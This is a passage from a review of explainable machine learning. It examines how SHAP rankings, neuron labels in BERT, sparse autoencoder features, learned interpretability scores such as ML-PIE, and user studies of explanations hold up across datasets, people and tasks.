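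### Rankings across hospitals and patient groups

What agreement between two hospitals means depends on whether the second hospital kept the first one's model or trained its own. In a linear model, an input's average importance is the size of its weight times the patients' average distance from the mean:

$$\overline{|\phi_i|}=|w_i|\;\overline{|x_i-\mu_i|},$$

where the bars denote averages over patients. If the second hospital keeps the model, the weights stay the same and only the spread of the inputs can change the ranking. Agreement then shows only that patients vary in similar ways. If the second hospital trains its own model, the weights can change as well. Agreement is then better evidence, although retraining noise makes it harder to achieve.

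*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares the SHAP rankings of the top ten inputs across retrained models. The researchers left out one intensive care unit at a time and trained on the rest. For their most consistent model, the average correlation across these splits and ordinary cross-validation was 0.91. They conclude that the models do not rely on quirks of particular units.

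That conclusion goes too far because the training sets overlap heavily. With five units, for instance, any two models would share three of the four units they learned from. The ranking would also stay the same if all the units shared a quirk, such as the way they recorded data.

*Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) compares rankings of 17 inputs in two separate patient databases, MIMIC-III and MC-MED. The rankings had a correlation of 0.865, which corresponds to an input typically moving two or three places. That agreement would be impressive if the rankings came from two separately trained models, but less so if one model was applied to both groups.

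The same distinction matters for *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection Using SHAP-Based Machine Learning on Tumor-Educated Platelet RNA*, which reports that 9 of the top 15 genes recurred in an outside cohort and takes this as support for the genes' biological relevance. It would be good support if models trained separately on each cohort had chosen the same genes, but a single model would tend to give the same genes high importance in any cohort.

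A study of jaw pain, *A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients*, also looked at the direction of the attributions, which rankings ignore. Among 639 patients at other sites, the most important input was still how far patients could open their mouths before treatment, and its effect had the same direction as at the original site. Attributions for an oral health questionnaire were more spread out at the new sites. The researchers explained this by the greater variety among the new patients, as the formula above would predict.

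These correlations are hard to interpret without the noise levels from the earlier studies:

| What changed | Correlation of importance rankings |
|---|---|
| SHAP's random seed and reference sample (*Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs*) | 0.94–0.97 |
| Random seed in training (*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*) | 0.917 for a linear model, 0.76–0.79 for tree-based models |
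| Training method (Matijevic and Yau) | 0.894 and 0.965 |
| Training patients, including which unit was left out (*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*) | 0.91, top ten inputs only |
| Patient database (*Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*) | 0.865 |

The correlation between the two patient databases is higher than the correlation between tree-based models that differed only in their random seed. The rows involve different models, data and numbers of inputs, so new patients may still make a difference. To measure that effect, a study would have to retrain its own model several times on the original data and compare the variation from retraining with the variation from new patients.

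A model kept unchanged can also go on using inputs that are no longer useful. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tests whether a model predicts better when it is given observation patterns (which measurements staff took and when) as well as the results. In MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care patients, adding the patterns reduced the model's prediction error (log loss) by 0.0056. When the researchers applied the model to eICU, a database covering many hospitals, the error was 0.0011 higher with the patterns than without them, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The patterns helped in 48% of the hospitals. A SHAP ranking of the unchanged model would still assign them importance, because the model still uses them.

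When the researchers trained on eICU instead, observation patterns improved predictions in held-out eICU hospitals and in both of the other patient groups they tried. This was still true when they cut the training data to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals may have mattered more than the number of patients.

Models can transfer better between cell lines than over time. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested models of gene activity in two human cell lines without retraining them. A linear model trained on one cell line ranked genes' responses in the other nearly as well as a model trained there (correlations of 0.399 and 0.442, respectively). A model trained on measurements from day 2 failed on measurements from day 7, with a correlation of 0.008. The importance of each input was also fairly stable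 across cell lines but changed sharply over time, so the researchers suggest treating such changes as a warning that a model will not transfer.

This is weak evidence for a warning system. The models had only two inputs, so only two rankings were possible. The response they predicted was the change from day 2 to day 7, so it was likely to relate differently to measurements from the two days. However, the researchers found the same pattern after recomputing the responses from an outside source.

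### One neuron, three meanings

Feature meanings have a similar problem. The best-known demonstration involves BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons represent by looking for a pattern in the sentences that activate each one most strongly, which is a common approach.

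The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, randomly selected Wikipedia text, and online novels. On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described events such as a dogfight in the Battle of Britain. In the novels, characters pulled a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each collection suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

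To see how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection a set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

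A random direction mixes the 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, so we have no reason to expect it to represent anything. Yet its top sentences had patterns just as often as a neuron's did. Finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

The annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. The paper describes the sample as 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections also add up to 25, so the average may be based on fewer than 25 neurons.

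The meanings also varied between annotators. One found 27 patterns in 30 sets and another found only 23 in 40, so some of the patterns may have been subjective.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the rest to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, so a different cluster lies furthest out in each. Unusual sentences contribute too. In the Quora collection, the most isolated 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of top activations. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most isolated 10%.

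"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction in BERT's activation space along which sentences about mathematics become more common, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the trend holds only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction that leads to more of them.

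To test for directions, they sorted the sentences of each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often a word occurred in each group. They looked for words that became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In the novels, 27.0% of neuron-word pairs had such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 7.4% had a trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages, and 5.9% had one in the same direction in both. Across all four collections, 1.9% had a trend.

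Most of these trends are therefore dataset-level at best, but some global directions do seem to exist. About 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four collections, compared with about 0.06% if the collections were unrelated (the product of their separate rates). The tokens with the most trends were quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is".

### Is the fault in the method?

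Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree that researchers should check labels on several datasets. But they argue that the BERT illusion arose instead because the researchers who reported it looked only at the strongest activations.

In one example of this problem, a neuron that responds to pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Only the dogs and the cat activate it. All three are animals, so a test restricted to those pictures gives the labels "animal" and "pet" the same perfect score. But "animal" wrongly predicts that the neuron will also respond to the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A score that counts these errors gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

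Oikarinen and colleagues ran a sanity check on 18 ways of scoring labels. They started with correct labels and randomly doubled the number of inputs marked as containing the concept, which should lower a good score. The score that uses only the strongest activations never fell, while the correlation between label and activation across all inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons. Only five scores passed both this check and a reverse one, in which the researchers removed half of the marks. Looking at top activations remains popular partly because people have to judge only a few inputs.

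A stricter test of neuron 221's label would have included questions about songs that did not activate the neuron, and the label might have failed that test on Quora alone. However, a dataset-level concept could pass the test on Quora and still fail on Wikipedia, because a score computed on one collection doesn't measure how well the concept fits another. Looking only at the top-activating sentences explains why wrong labels seemed so convincing, but it can't be the whole reason the patterns failed to transfer. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the word trends from sentences at all levels of activation, and most of the trends still disappeared when they added a second collection.

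### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers have since developed other ways to find meaningful directions. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to reconstruct this activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026).

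*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests how well probes and sparse autoencoder features detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. The researchers trained probes and selected the best autoencoder features on one question-answering dataset, such as SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and then tested both on other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on a set of questions about equations. On two other datasets, only a few of the top features did well, and on one of those they matched the probe. Changing the training data could make both methods considerably worse, even though the task was the same.

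There were often features that worked on the new data, but the usual selection procedure could miss them. The procedure ranks features by how well they separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset. When there are many features to choose from, some will do this well because of something peculiar to that dataset, such as its phrasing. Scores on the same dataset can't distinguish these from features that track answerability in general. It would be better to choose features by their performance on two datasets and test them on a third.

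Results for images are more encouraging. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder features did better on unfamiliar kinds of images than classifiers using the vision model's original representation. The researchers also measured how well individual features match broad categories, in the way that "dog" covers many breeds. In DINOv2, one of the vision models, 593 of 491,520 autoencoder features scored above 0.75 on this measure, compared with none of the 61,440 original features and 6 of 491,520 random directions.

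That is strong evidence that autoencoders find structure that single neurons lack, although the 593 are only about 0.1% of the features. The classification result is weaker evidence about what features mean, because a classifier combines many features and can succeed on new images even if one feature's label no longer fits. To test the label, researchers would have to check whether that feature still responds to the same concept in the new images, and to little else.

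Rank correlations and overlap scores compare explanations with each other, so they don't measure whether an explanation helps or misleads anyone. The German loan applicant might spend a year building up savings because of one SHAP run, when another would have led them to ask for a smaller loan, or they might ignore both. A neuron label that fails on Wikipedia could still be useful to someone who works only with Quora questions.

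## Learned scores: predicting what one person finds interpretable

Interpretability scores that only count a model's parts don't take the reader into account. In symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a dataset, the parts are variables, constants and operations. *GESR* (2026), a search method, still measures complexity this way. But sin(cos(x)) and x + y both have three parts, and most people would find the second easier to understand. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), an analysis of a competition that scored simplicity by size, acknowledges that some constructs make a formula harder to read without making it much longer.

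### A general score from 334 people

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random formulas and tested people on them in an online survey of eight multiple-choice questions. Four questions tested whether respondents could work out a formula's output. In one, they had to choose which of four options was closest to the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The answer was −41. The other four tested whether respondents could tell how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within bounds. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

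The researchers recruited through university departments, Reddit and Twitter, and 334 people gave 2,672 answers. The researchers then grouped formulas that had the same values for four features:

- the total number of parts, $\ell$
- the number of operations, $n_o$
- the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots, $n_{nao}$
- the number of times one non-arithmetic operation directly follows another, as in sin(cos(x)), $n_{naoc}$

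For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 80% of the answers were correct and the average confidence was 0.5, the group's interpretability was 40%. They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers and fitted a linear formula to the remaining 73:

$$M = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Adding another variable with a plus sign lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two parts and one operation. Wrapping a sine around a cosine lowers it by 8.6 points: 0.2 for the extra part, 0.5 for the operation, 3.4 because the operation is non-arithmetic, and 4.5 for the nesting.

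The researchers checked the score by leaving out one group of formulas at a time and predicting its interpretability from the other groups. The R² was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than always predicting the average. Each respondent answered questions about several formulas, so most of the people who answered questions about a left-out group had also answered questions about other groups. The check is therefore evidence that the score transfers to new kinds of formulas, but not that it transfers to new people. The researchers did not fit separate scores for novices and experts, because they had few respondents and an uneven spread of expertise.

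They then used the score to search for formulas on 13 datasets. On 12 of them, the most accurate formulas fitted the training data significantly better than those from searches that minimised size. The researchers suggest that a score with four features lets more varied formulas survive the search. They also considered the formulas at least as easy to read, but this was their own judgement from looking at examples.

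Unlike the personal scores that followed it, the general score depends partly on whether people got the answers right.

### ML-PIE: learning from one person's choices

In ML-PIE, which Virgolin and colleagues built in 2021, a user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. The system learns the user's interpretability score from these clicks while it searches for better formulas. The search starts with 256 small random formulas and improves them over 50 generations by recombining and altering them, favouring those that no other formula beats on both accuracy and estimated interpretability. After about ten minutes, it returns a set of formulas that range from accurate but complex to simple but less accurate.

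In one pair the researchers show, the first formula has 19 parts, including eight different variables, and the second has six: (ln|x₁₂| + x₄) × x₄.

A small neural network gives each formula a score between −1 and 1. It has six inputs: the four features of the general score, the number of constants and the number of different variables. After each click, ML-PIE adjusts the network to reduce the loss

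$$\mathcal{L} = l\,(\hat\psi_1 - \hat\psi_2),$$

where $\hat\psi_1$ and $\hat\psi_2$ are the scores of the two formulas. The label $l$ is −1 if the user picked the first formula and 1 if they picked the second. Reducing the loss therefore raises the score of the chosen formula relative to the other.

A toy version shows how one update works. Suppose the score is a weight times the number of parts, and the weight starts at 0.01. The 19-part formula scores 0.19 and the six-part formula 0.06, which is the wrong order for a user who prefers short formulas. The user picks the second formula, so $l$ is 1 and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises by 19 − 6 = 13 for each unit of weight. With ML-PIE's learning rate of 0.001, the weight falls by 0.013, to −0.003. The formulas now score −0.057 and −0.018, which puts the shorter one first, and the loss drops to −0.039.

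The real network has three layers of 100 units, so its updates are less tidy than the toy version's, but one click still changes the scores of formulas that the user has never seen. In the toy version, one click makes every long formula score below every short one, whatever the variables are. The search uses only the ranking of the formulas, so the size of a score means nothing by itself.

ML-PIE shows the user the formulas whose scores are most uncertain. It scores each formula ten times, switching off a random quarter of the network's units each time. The average is the formula's score and the spread is its uncertainty. If one formula's scores all lie near 0.4 and another's range from −0.2 to 0.7, an answer about the second should teach the network more. Virgolin and colleagues tested this using the general score in place of a user. The network learned the ranking faster from the uncertain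 formulas than from randomly chosen ones.

An untrained network would steer the search at random, so ML-PIE first trains it briefly on 100 random formulas labelled with the general score. This warm-up also helps users who give few answers.

### How much did the students' scores differ?

Sixty-one engineering students in Italy and Sweden used ML-PIE on one or both of two datasets, with 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit applicants. The datasets include information about race and sex, but the variables had no names, so the students' views about either could not affect their choices.

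Before each click, the network's scores predicted which formula the user would pick, and these predictions were rarely wrong. This tests the scores on new formulas for the same person, but the test may have been easy. In pairs like the one with formulas of 19 and six parts, size alone would usually predict the choice. Virgolin and colleagues do not report how often size or the general score would have predicted the same choices.

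To compare users, they had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas from all the searches. They measured the difference between two rankings with the Spearman footrule. It adds up how many places each formula moves between ranking $R$ and ranking $S$, then rescales the total:

$$F(R,S)=\frac{3}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\bigl|R(f_i)-S(f_i)\bigr|$$

Here $r$ is the number of formulas, and $q$ is $r^2$ if $r$ is even and $r^2-1$ if it is odd. Identical rankings give 0, random rankings give 1 on average, and reversed rankings give about 1.5. With four formulas, swapping the top two moves each by one place, so the footrule is 3/16 × 2 = 0.375.

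One can also convert the footrule into the average number of places a formula moves, which is about $F \times r/3$:

| Rankings compared | Average footrule | Average move among 9,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Two students' networks | 0.13 | 390 places |
| A student's network and the general score | 0.20 | 600 places |
| A student's network and formula size | 0.25 | 750 places |
| Two unrelated rankings | 1 | 3,000 places |

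The typical student's network was thus closer to another student's than to either general measure. But some pairs of networks differed much more than average, and Virgolin and colleagues take this as evidence that some users need a personal score.

These figures compare the students' networks rather than the students themselves, so they could overstate or understate how much the students agreed. All the networks had the same six inputs and the same kind of warm-up, so they would have resembled each other even if the students disagreed. But training involves chance, and each network learned from different pairs, so two networks trained by the same student would also differ, by an amount nobody measured. Retraining noise creates the same problem for comparisons between hospitals.

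If a student's networks from the two datasets resemble each other more than they resemble other students' networks, the scores reflect something stable about that student. The study's own data might allow a partial test of this, since the numbers of runs imply that 33 students completed both datasets.

### Which formulas the students preferred

At the end of each run, students compared ML-PIE's formulas with similarly accurate ones from searches that had used the general score or size. They did not know which were which. For simple formulas, the method hardly mattered. For more complex ones, the results were mixed:

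| Dataset | ML-PIE or the general score | ML-PIE or formula size |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | ML-PIE ahead by almost 15% | ML-PIE ahead by 20% |
| German credit | ML-PIE ahead by 10% | Size ahead by about 7% |

Formula size did better than a personal score on the German data. Virgolin and colleagues explain that simple sums of variables already predicted credit risk fairly well there. The formulas therefore contained few difficult operations and differed mainly in length, so a personal score could add little.

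The leads are small. If each of the 45 students with a run on the German dataset judged one pair, a 7% lead is about three answers, and the 15% lead on Boston is about seven. Virgolin and colleagues call the preference marginal. They expected a stronger preference with experts in housing or credit, and with a network that could account for which variables a formula contains.

### The 2024 follow-up

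In *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models* (2024), Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues gave the network more detailed inputs. These are counts of each operation, each variable and the constants, plus three measures of the formula's shape. They wanted a system that could also handle other models, such as decision trees. For the Boston data, which has 13 variables, the network took 24 inputs instead of six.

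They first tested the new system on simulated users, each of whom chose between formulas by a fixed rule. One rule used the formula's size and another used the general score. The other three gave each operation and variable its own penalty, which in two of the rules depended on where it appeared in the formula. The network learned the size rule most easily. It could not fully learn the ranking produced by the most complicated rule, however many answers it received, because the counts were not detailed enough.

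In the simulations, the benefit of the original design's warm-up also disappeared after about 20 to 25 answers. The design's method of asking about uncertain formulas was generally no better than asking about random ones, and became better only after 200 to 400 answers, far more than people usually give. Nadizar and colleagues therefore switched to random pairs, but kept the warm-up in case users gave very few answers.

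They then recruited 42 students, who used the system on the Boston data and on a dataset about buildings' heating needs. On average, the students preferred the non-personalised formulas in the blind comparison. The network also predicted their choices much less well than in 2021.

Nadizar and colleagues offer several explanations. The students were not experts in the subject and received no reward, and they gave only about 50 answers per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier study. The network also had more inputs to learn about. In the simulations, it typically needed at least 50 answers to rank formulas well.

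The researchers add that students who gave many answers did tend to prefer the personalised formulas. This fits their explanation, but the students chose how many answers to give. Those who gave more may have been more careful, or may have had tastes that were easier to learn. To test the explanation, an experiment would have to assign people at random to give 50 or 150 answers.

The warm-up may also have contributed. It used only 20 pairs labelled with the general score, so the network began as a rough copy of that score. Few answers from a student adjusted the network only slightly, so that student was comparing formulas found using a rough copy of the general score with formulas found using the score itself or exact size.

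Another difficulty for personalisation is that the 2024 study compared relatively complex formulas, the kind for which personal scores had seemed to help in 2021.

### Starting from other people's scores

If 50 answers are too few, one solution is to use other people's answers as well. Virgolin and colleagues suggested in 2021 that ML-PIE could start from a network trained for other users or for a similar domain, such as healthcare. The warm-up already does something like this, because it starts each new user with a score derived from 334 other people.

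In the 2024 simulations, the warm-up with the general score had significantly improved the network's ranking after five answers for four of the five simulated users' rules, all except size. But every rule penalised each added part, so all the simulated users preferred shorter formulas, other things being equal. The general score also rates shorter formulas higher, so the successful transfer is unsurprising. A real person might prefer a longer formula because it spells out a familiar calculation.

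Nadizar and colleagues also ran new searches using networks already trained on simulated users' answers, without collecting any more answers. The resulting formulas were neither significantly better nor worse than those from searches that trained the network as they ran. This shows that a trained network can be useful in another search, but the simulated user's rule was the same in both.

Neither study tested whether a network trained on one real person's choices predicts a second person's, or whether a network trained on one dataset works on another. The footrule does not measure this either, because two networks can agree with each other and both be wrong about what the second person would choose.

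A simple, direct test would have two students, A and B, each train a network and then answer the same 50 new pairs of formulas. The formulas in each pair would be about equally long, so that students could not choose by length. Suppose B's own network predicts 40 of B's choices. B could have used A's score if A's network predicts 39 of them, but needed a personal score if it predicts only 28. The test should also compare both networks with the general score on the same choices. B should answer the pairs a second time, because no network can be expected to predict B's answers more consistently than B repeats them.

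To test whether other people's scores are a useful starting point, researchers could randomly assign new users to begin with either a network trained on earlier users or the usual warm-up. They would then compare how many answers each group needed to reach the same accuracy.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for written explanations, using models trained to imitate how individual annotators explain their decisions. A classifier tested whether text generated for one annotator was more recognisable as theirs than text generated for the others. A score of 0 means it was not, and a score near 1 means it was as recognisable as the annotator's own writing. The paper also notes that ordinary similarity measures reward content that all annotators share. Easy pairs of formulas cause the same problem for ML-PIE, because a network can predict them without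 learning anything about the individual.

Transfer between people is also largely untested for other learned scores. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, had 24 people rate explanations of image classifiers and trained a network to predict the most common rating. They tested it on new images and new explanation methods, but not on new people. The best correlation was 0.50 for whether an explanation matched how the raters would have explained the image themselves, and only 0.25 for whether it was easy to understand. The raters also agreed less about ease of understanding, so the network had less of a common opinion to learn.

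*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) collected 206 people's ratings of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different outcome. Language models trained on these ratings predicted which of three levels a rating fell into with up to 85% accuracy. The researchers also trained models to imitate four individuals, some of whom were much harder to imitate than others. A method that works for the average user may therefore fail for people with the least typical tastes, who would gain the most from a personal score.

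### Taking a score to another dataset

Transfer between datasets looks harder. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attempt to use people's responses in the search for a model, found signs that different simple measures of interpretability suited different datasets. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings on three datasets. The correlations varied widely in size and direction, and no combination of scores worked reliably across all three.

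The design of ML-PIE also makes transfer between datasets difficult. Virgolin and colleagues ask for answers during the search because formulas collected beforehand might not resemble those that the search produces. For the same reason, a network trained during one search may not work well on formulas from another. The six inputs of the 2021 version mean the same thing for every dataset, but most of the 2024 inputs do not. For example, an input may count occurrences of x₅, which is a different variable in each dataset. The heating data has only eight variables, so its network has 19 inputs instead of Boston's 24, and neither network can simply replace the other.

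Even a score that ranks everything correctly on one dataset may reflect the wrong preferences. Researchers have fitted personal scores to other kinds of models and explanations, including additive models (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025) and if-then rules (*PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026). PREF-XAI is a method that infers how much weight a user gives to each property of a rule, based on how the user ranks a few rules that explain a prediction. Greco and colleagues tested it on simulated users, whose true weights they knew.

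In the PREF-XAI worked example, rules explain why a model classed a tumour as benign. The simulated user gave the most weight to keeping rules short (0.157) and almost none to confirmation (0.003), a measure that compares how often a rule's conditions hold in benign and other cases. PREF-XAI inferred a weight of 0 for shortness and 0.180 for confirmation. Its ranking still had the right top five rules and differed from the user's by only three swaps between neighbouring rules.

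The wrong weights did no harm because 12 of the 15 rules had the same length, so a preference for short rules hardly affected the order. Confirmation also tended to rise with support (the share of cases a rule covers), which the user did care about. Greco and colleagues do not consider the mismatch a problem, because the two measures are often correlated. But on a dataset where rules ranged from one condition to six, the same score would not reflect rule length, which this user cared about most.

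ML-PIE's scores might not transfer even to the same person and the same formula once the variables have names, because none of its six inputs captures what a variable means. To the students, x₄/x₉ was just a division. A loan officer would recognise debt divided by income as a familiar ratio, and might prefer a longer formula that contained it to a shorter one that multiplied debt by age.

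## User studies: does an explanation work equally well for different people and tasks?

Learned scores predict which formula a person will prefer, and some pairs of ML-PIE users seemed to have quite different preferences. These differences matter less if the same explanation helps everyone equally. To test this, some researchers give people explanations, measure what they understand or decide, and compare people with different traits. Others keep the explanations the same and change the task.

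### Age and personality

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check a classifier that flags toxic internet comments. For each comment, participants saw the classifier's prediction and the ten words that mattered most according to LIME, highlighted in the text and ranked in a bar chart. They could correct the prediction or change a word's weight. After 20 minutes, they answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

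The researchers compared these scores with age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Participants who were older or more open (curious and interested in new ideas) tended to score lower on understanding, and none of the other factors was related to it. According to their regression, a 60-year-old would score about 1.7 points lower than a 30-year-old with the same personality. Each extra point of openness, on a seven-point scale, lowered the predicted score by about half a point. Age and the five personality traits together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores.

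The openness result may be due to chance or measurement error. The main analyses tested 33 relationships between a trait and an outcome, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The personality questionnaire was also very short and is known to measure openness less reliably than the other traits. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error because more open people also, unexpectedly, seemed to trust the system less. The age result is statistically stronger, but some of the questions were about the interface, so older participants may have had more trouble with the software than with the explanations.

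The study provides little evidence about expertise, because 95% of participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question whether personalising explanations by fine-grained traits is worthwhile. But everyone in their study saw the same type of explanation, so it can't show whether different people need different types. Suppose the average scores were as follows, with a second type of explanation that shows similar comments instead of highlighted words:

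| | Highlighted words | Similar comments, if one type suits everyone | Similar comments, if needs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Older users | 9 | 7 | 12 |

In the first scenario, age predicts understanding, but highlighted words are best for everyone, so there is no reason to personalise. In the second, older users should get similar comments. The study only provides data for the first column, which is the same in both scenarios, so it can't show which one is true. It also can't rule out that a trait that made no difference with highlighted words might matter with another type of explanation. The study had no group without explanations, so older participants might have understood the system less well even without them.

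How well people thought they understood the system was almost unrelated to how well they did understand it, with a correlation of 0.01. If explanations had been personalised based on whether users said they had understood the last one, their answers would have given almost no information about their actual understanding.

### Need for cognition and experience with AI

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) varied the type of explanation. After eight practice cases with feedback, 288 people each decided whether to approve eight loan applications. One group worked without AI, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP attributions, a rule, or changes that would have reversed the prediction.

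The researchers split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait describing how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They had expected people with a high need for cognition to make better decisions with explanations and to find the task easier. Neither difference was significant (p = 0.78 for accuracy and 0.47 for cognitive load, measured by how difficult people found each decision). Given the margin of error, accuracy could still differ by perhaps five percentage points.

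Both groups also ranked the applicant's details as most important, the explanation second and the information about the AI last. The model's confidence had a much clearer effect than the personality trait. The odds that a participant agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when it was confident.

Earlier studies of music recommendation, nutrition and tutoring found that need for cognition did matter. Cau and Spano suggest that its influence may shrink as tasks become more complex, but they did not test this by varying the complexity of their task.

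Their result is better evidence against personalising by this trait than a study with one type of explanation could provide, but it is not conclusive. They planned the comparison to detect an average difference between the two groups, which could be zero even if rules suited one group and similar cases suited the other. Only about 48 people saw each type of explanation, roughly 24 from each half of the scale, so that pattern would have been hard to detect. The abstract still recommends tailoring explanation styles to users' personality traits, which the results do not support.

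Experience with AI may matter more. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Different groups saw the suggestion either without an explanation or with feature attributions, shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart or as text.

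When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, one of the two had to be wrong. The researchers could therefore count how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, and how often the AI rescued them from a mistake:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all formats | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| AI experience, all formats | 32.3% | 47.1% |
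| No AI experience, text | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| AI experience, text | 36.9% | 51.1% |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. People with AI experience were more selective with text, but bar charts misled them 59.0% of the time, so no format was safest for everyone.

This pattern could justify giving different people different explanations, but the evidence is thin. In a statistical model, text swayed people with AI experience less, but the model did not separate good advice from bad. The odds of switching with text were about 6.5 times the odds with no explanation for people without AI experience, and about 1.8 times for people with it. The breakdown in the table is only descriptive, and some of its percentages are based on few decisions. Only 74 people saw the text explanations, and the AI was wrong in about four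 of their 15 cases.

Comparisons between formats are also less reliable than comparisons between people, because the formats were tested in two different rounds. In the first round, the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions and tested no explanation and highlighting. In the second, they used a real model and tested text and bar charts.

Spillner and colleagues also found that many people barely read the explanations. In the second round, they hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Differences between users may therefore come partly from how much they read, and tailoring an explanation would do little for someone who skips it.

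### Machine learning experts and lay users

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared lay people with experts. Participants saw a photo with an image classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a feature attribution heatmap, which highlights the parts of the photo that most influenced the label. Others saw the three most similar training photos with the same label. The test included ordinary photos and adversarial ones, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

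They tested 320 lay people, about half of them on ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 categories of objects and animals. They then repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, using one type of heatmap, GradCAM:

| | GradCAM heatmap | Similar photos |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Experts | 68.0% | 76.7% |

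Experts and lay people both did better with similar photos than with heatmaps, and the experts did no better than lay people with either explanation. This suggests that knowing how a heatmap works does not make it more useful for spotting a wrong label. But only five experts used heatmaps and six used similar photos. The 8.7-point gap between these two sets of experts is about twice its standard error, so it could still be due to chance.

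The experts' expertise was in machine learning, not in the birds and household objects in the photos. Experts in a subject may use explanations quite differently. For example, a radiologist could notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a lung, while a machine learning researcher might not.

### Who takes part in the studies

Most studies cover a narrow range of people. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Almost half, 99, did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the other 107, 81.3% recruited only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, 8.4% recruited only from other countries, and 10.3% recruited from both. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries have about 12% of the world's population.

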